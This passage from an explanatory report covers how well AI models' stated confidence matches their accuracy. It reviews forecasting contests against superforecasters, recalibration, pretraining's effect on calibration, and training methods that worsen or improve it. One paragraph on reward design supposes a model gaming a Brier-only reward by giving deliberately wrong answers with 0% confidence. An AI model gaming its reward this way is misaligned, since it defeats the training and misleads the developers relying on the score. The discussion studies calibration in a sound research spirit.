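Outside such tests, a model can often decline to answer instead of guessing. One way to measure how often it guesses is to take the questions it didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly rather than declined.

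Models differ in how readily they decline to answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer about 19% of the time, more than any other model they tested. Anthropic's models almost always answered and expressed doubt by stating lower probabilities.

A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, because the rate doesn't depend on the probabilities the model states. A model that answered every question would have a guessing rate of 100%, but it would be perfectly calibrated if it said "30% sure" whenever it had a 30% chance of being right. A model that declined nearly every question it couldn't answer would still be overconfident if it said it was certain of its answers and 15% of them were wrong.

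The rate also doesn't show how far to trust an answer. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 20, giving 12 wrong answers. A second model answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the other 60, giving six wrong answers. Their rates are very different, but 87% of the answers each model gives are right.

The measures are related because declining at the right times requires some ability to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, and a well-calibrated model can apply that rule. But a model can also get a low rate of wrong answers by being cautious about everything, including questions it would have got right. Models also refuse some questions for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. In ConfidenceBench,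 most refusals to name a word from a book were about copyright.

### Forecasting future events

Forecasting is the best test of probabilities because nobody can look up the answer and most events are neither certain nor impossible. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

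In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with parity but don't prove it, because the comparison could easily miss a small difference.

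Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, also points out that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and update them, which makes them accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from the 2024 results and that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

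The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by running live contests between AI systems and ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site. In the spring contest, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The AI systems couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. To score each question, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened and multiplies it by 100.

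| Contest | Professionals' lead over the ten best AI systems, per question |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

A lead of 20 points is like giving an outcome 70% when the AI systems give it 57%, and a lead of 0.26 is like giving it 70% when they give it 69.8%. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference could easily be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another live contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August.

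The best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. Most are specialized and built around general models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models used on their own are about six months behind.

Parity on these scores is not parity in calibration, because the scores also reward discrimination.

Some systems may also be well calibrated because they copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current market price, and Good Judgment notes that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. If market prices are well calibrated, a system that copies them will be too, even if it cannot estimate how much it knows. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 ForecastBench entrants had scored worse than the market price they were given. None had clearly beaten it after a correction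 for the number of entrants tested.

### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

Developers often recalibrate a model's forecasts before submitting them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so a model may forecast 60% for an event whose real probability is 85%. Their system combines the forecasts of several AI agents that search the news independently, then moves the combined forecast away from 50%.

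It does this with Platt scaling, which can also correct a general lean toward yes or no. Without that second correction, Platt scaling is the same formula that Mandel and Barnes used on the Canadian intelligence forecasts. Both sets of forecasts were too cautious.

This caution may be compatible with the overconfidence in the document study, because the two tasks involve different judgments. A model answering a question about a document gives the probability that its own answer is right, while a forecasting model gives the probability of an event that someone else has described. Averaging several forecasts also tends to make the result too cautious, as it does with human analysts.

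Recalibration can change whether an AI system or a human crowd scores better. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier AI system that had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 past Metaculus questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. After Platt scaling, the AI system's score improved to 0.0934. The crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated, though doing so might have improved them too.

Newer systems may need less recalibration. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, built a system that forecasts each question five times, averages the results and recalibrates the average with Platt scaling. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, it did better than Cassi's system at the time and significantly beat the market price. The paper's summary reports a significant gain from recalibration, but its tests found no significant effect on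 the full system. Recalibration helped mainly when the model couldn't search for information and relied on a crude base rate. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Cassi's system as a series of searches and combined forecasts, with no separate recalibration step. Metaculus reports that developers in its contests disagree about whether recalibration helps.

A correction learned on one kind of question may not suit another. Shen fitted a simple correction to a medium-sized Qwen2.5 model. The best correction for science questions would leave a stated confidence of 95% almost unchanged, while the best one for questions about common misconceptions would lower it to about 58%.

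## Whether capable AI can be assumed to be well calibrated

Tests of current models can't show how well calibrated their successors will be. There is, however, a general argument, based on how language models learn, that capable AI should be well calibrated. It explains some results, but it applies best to models that have had only the first stage of training, and few people use those models.

### Predicting text

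In that stage, called pretraining, a model predicts each token of existing text and receives the logarithmic score as a penalty. Suppose that after a certain phrase, the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, then

Average penalty = −0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

If a model assigns probability p to an outcome that occurs 70% of the time, its average cross-entropy penalty is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is 0.69 if p is 50%, 0.61 if p is 70%, 0.76 if p is 90% and 1.39 if p is 99%. The slope, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7, so the penalty is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call calibration "a natural consequence of the standard cross-entropy objective" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

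The calculation shows that a perfect predictor would be calibrated, but no real model is perfect. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that an imperfect model is still close to calibrated if no simple adjustment to its probabilities would reduce its penalty much.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this idea to whole answers. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its penalty. They argue that pretraining should already have made such easy improvements. They have not proved this, but they tested its implications. For each question, they drew 50 answers from a model, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share as the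 model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

The small base models were about as well calibrated as the large ones, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. These results are the best evidence that AI can be well calibrated without special effort, but they suggest that the calibration comes from the training objective rather than from capability.

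*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) does link calibration to capability, suggesting that calibration "may increase with scale". Of the medical exam answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96%, 93% were right, compared with 55% for the older GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. But GPT-4 also knew much more medicine, which alone could explain much of the difference.

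### Practice, costs and corrections

Models also get far more practice than people. An executive who forecasts the stock market's annual return sees one result a year, while a model in pretraining gets a score on every token it predicts. Researchers can then train it on thousands of questions with known answers in a single run.

Miscalibration is also a problem for an AI system that acts on its own. Suppose it should ask for help whenever its chance of failure is above 10%. If it is 95% confident where 70% would be right, it will go ahead without asking and fail three times in ten. Good confidence estimates can also make answers more accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than a majority vote.

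Developers therefore have a reason to want calibrated models. But the harm caused by miscalibration leads to better calibration only if someone measures it and changes the training in response. Overconfident doctors and executives also make harmful mistakes, and many remain overconfident.

Recalibration takes little work when a developer has questions with known answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard method for token probabilities, which fits a simple correction to a separate set of such questions. The method in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It is harder to find questions similar enough to those the model will be asked in use. The similarity matters because a correction that works for science questions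 may not work for questions about common misconceptions.

### What predicting text doesn't teach

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, even when it is false. If nine out of ten pages about a myth repeat it, a model that predicts those pages well will give the myth a 90% probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their result to fail on questions about common misconceptions.

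They also measured how often a model repeats an answer, not the confidence it states when asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn from text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. By contrast, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models already contain information about their accuracy but fail to use it when stating their confidence. Its method reads that information from inside the model and adjusts the stated confidence to match, which reduced calibration error in every model tested.

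Reasoning can also make models less well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation requires a model to predict its answer fairly well before it starts writing. On a hard math problem, it usually can't do this until it has worked through the steps. When base models reasoned before answering math questions, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it in much less than 100% of attempts. Current models are good at such problems because they reason, so this exception covers much of what capable AI does.

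A well-calibrated base model can still write falsehoods. If its training text contains no information about someone's birthday, it can give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is perfectly calibrated, and then write one of those dates without any sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

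### When guessing pays

After pretraining, companies train models further to follow instructions and solve problems, and compare them on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. With one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer costs k points, then

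Expected score from guessing = 0.2 − 0.8k

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining to answer earns 0. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is zero when k is 0.25, so with any larger penalty it should decline. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2 points, apparently by mistake. They propose that existing benchmarks state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer.

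This arithmetic explains why models guess, but not why they sound certain. If a model guesses and says it is only 20% sure, a grader who looks only at the answer will give it the same mark as if it had claimed to be certain. Right-or-wrong grading therefore doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, and other parts of training can push its stated confidence up. For example, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate models' answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the models.

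### How later training can spoil calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the pretrained model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. After further training, the match was much weaker. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so a change in knowledge can't easily explain the drop in calibration.

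Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, still with the logarithmic penalty, were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through Direct Preference Optimization. This method trains a model to favor some answers over others and doesn't use a proper scoring rule. The result suggests that the kind of further training affects calibration.

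*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". Here the two are the same model, but the teacher is also given extra information, such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer and states its confidence, and training then moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's. This passes on useful knowledge about the answer. But the teacher is nearly 100% confident because it has the solution, and the student learns the same confidence even though it won't have a solution when it is deployed.

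The table shows two models before and after one version of this training.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 31.0% to 49.1% | 89.7% to 97.2% | 58.7 to 48.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B, using software tools | 64.7% to 67.6% | 97.1% to 99.6% | 32.4 to 32.0 points |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 33.8% to 45.2% | 83.1% to 88.2% | 49.3 to 43.0 points |
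| Olmo-3-7B, using software tools | 54.4% to 67.6% | 91.1% to 98.1% | 36.7 to 30.5 points |

Overconfidence fell after distillation in every row of the table because accuracy rose more than confidence did, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation makes overconfidence worse. The training still did some harm by raising confidence. If Qwen3-8B had learned the same science and kept its original confidence, it would have been overconfident by about 41 points instead of 48.

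They also describe a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", because average confidence after distillation stayed near 100% in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. But if accuracy rises with size while confidence stays the same, miscalibration falls. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that a larger model can know more without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

The proposed remedy replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. The student attempts each question several times without help and is then trained to state the share of attempts it got right as its confidence. On science questions, this cut Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error from 49 points to 27 and left its accuracy about the same, but the model became underconfident by 12 points.

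### Rewarding calibration

Developers can also reward good calibration directly. Damani and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the model's stated confidence. Their reward is

Reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

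The first term is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would cause the same problem even if the first term stayed. An honest guess with 20% confidence would score −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero.

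Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on more questions of this kind and on six other sets covering trivia, math, science and common sense.

| Training after pretraining | Accuracy, familiar kind | Calibration error, familiar kind | Accuracy, new kinds | Calibration error, new kinds |
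|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Rewarding a model only for right answers made its calibration worse on new kinds of question, where its accuracy hardly changed. Assuming the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on these questions rose from about 93% to almost 100%. Asking the trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the calibration error only a little, from 46 points to 39.

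Compared with rewarding only right answers, the calibration reward cut the model's calibration error by 34 points on the familiar kind of question and by 25 points on new kinds. The remaining error was 3 points on familiar questions and 21 on new kinds, so a developer who tested the model only on familiar questions would greatly underestimate the error that users asking other kinds would face. The model also sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same new question, with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%. The military officers and officials who judged opposite statements about security made the same kind of mistake.

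Other studies also find that calibration carries over only partly to new subjects. In *CALIBER* (2026), training models on math problems improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, but the paper concludes that calibration on unfamiliar questions "remains challenging". When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on software tools and tested it on chemistry, their remedy cut its calibration error from 60 points to 36, which is still very large.

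Researchers disagree about whether calibration training makes models less accurate. Damani and colleagues' model lost less than one point of accuracy on familiar questions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training turned most of a model's confident errors into low-confidence ones without harming its reasoning. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, it got 66% of science questions right, compared with 75% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In theory, the strategy that maximizes this reward loses no accuracy, but training may not produce it.

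"Calibration fine-tuning" can also mean training a model to produce random numbers with specified frequencies. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models this way in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. The models improved even on kinds of distribution they had not practiced, and many gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but their arithmetic reasoning often got worse. These results are not evidence about confidence in answers, because a model can learn to choose each of six outcomes with the right frequency without learning how often its answers are right.

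These experiments show that developers can train models to be better calibrated, but all of them used fairly small models. Companies rarely publish how they train their best models, so it is often unclear whether they use these methods.

### Which lessons from people carry over

Some findings about people, such as the hard-easy effect, are largely statistical and apply to models too. Choosing the best performers on a test partly selects for luck. A developer who tests ten versions of a model and releases the best calibrated one should therefore expect it to do somewhat worse on new questions, as we would expect of forecasters chosen for one good year.

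Tournament chess players see an accurate rating for years and still believe they deserve a higher one. A model can't disregard its training score in this way, because training changes the model directly. But people and models both need feedback on their confidence. Amateur bridge players who learned only whether contracts succeeded remained badly calibrated, and so did the model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers.

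Kalai and colleagues contrast models, which are always taking tests, with people, who learn to express uncertainty through hard experience. But people seem not to learn this very well from experience. Finance executives widened their forecast ranges only slightly after the market surprised them, and experienced security officials were about as overconfident as the public.

Incentives probably matter more for models than for people. Paying bridge players according to their Brier scores did not change their forecasts, while rewarding a model in a similar way greatly changed its stated confidence. The players had a single session and no practice at improving their scores, whereas training adjusted the model after each batch of answers. The weak effect of prizes on people is therefore weak evidence about models. But institutions and training can both reward the wrong thing. Exams often reward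 guessing by students as well as models, and experts in demand from the media tended to be more overconfident.

Some human overconfidence comes from a wish to think well of oneself or protect a reputation. Copying a teacher's certainty is enough to make a model overconfident, so we don't need such a motive to explain the overconfidence in these experiments. Findings about threats to experts' identity therefore probably don't carry over directly to models. Human vanity could still affect models indirectly, through the confident text they learn from and the raters who prefer confident answers. Even without the motive, good calibration isn't guaranteed, because people give ranges that are too narrow even on anonymous quizzes where they have little to gain.

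Human experts and AI models both have trouble with calibration on unfamiliar questions. Economists didn't widen their ranges enough when forecasting further ahead, and calibration training helps models less on new kinds of question. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them significantly miscalibrated in languages with little available text, even though the training didn't include those languages. Developers can train a model on many more subjects than a person could study, which leaves fewer questions unfamiliar but doesn't show how well calibrated the model will be on the rest.

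The hardest cases are questions whose answers arrive late or never. Damani and colleagues' reward needs the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs a way to check each attempt, and where none exists, they suggest estimating success from how consistent the answers are. But consistent answers can all be wrong, as were the six measurements in particle physics that agreed until 1973. Developers can also test models on old questions that have since been answered, but the answers may have been in a model's pretraining data.

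Pretraining can't fill this gap. Text about an unanswered question contains people's opinions, and a model that predicts it well learns how common each opinion is, not how likely it is to be true. Short-term forecasts provide some evidence about long-term calibration, since political experts who were well calibrated in the short term tended to be better calibrated in the long term too. We don't yet know whether this is true of AI systems, because their long-term forecasts have not come due.
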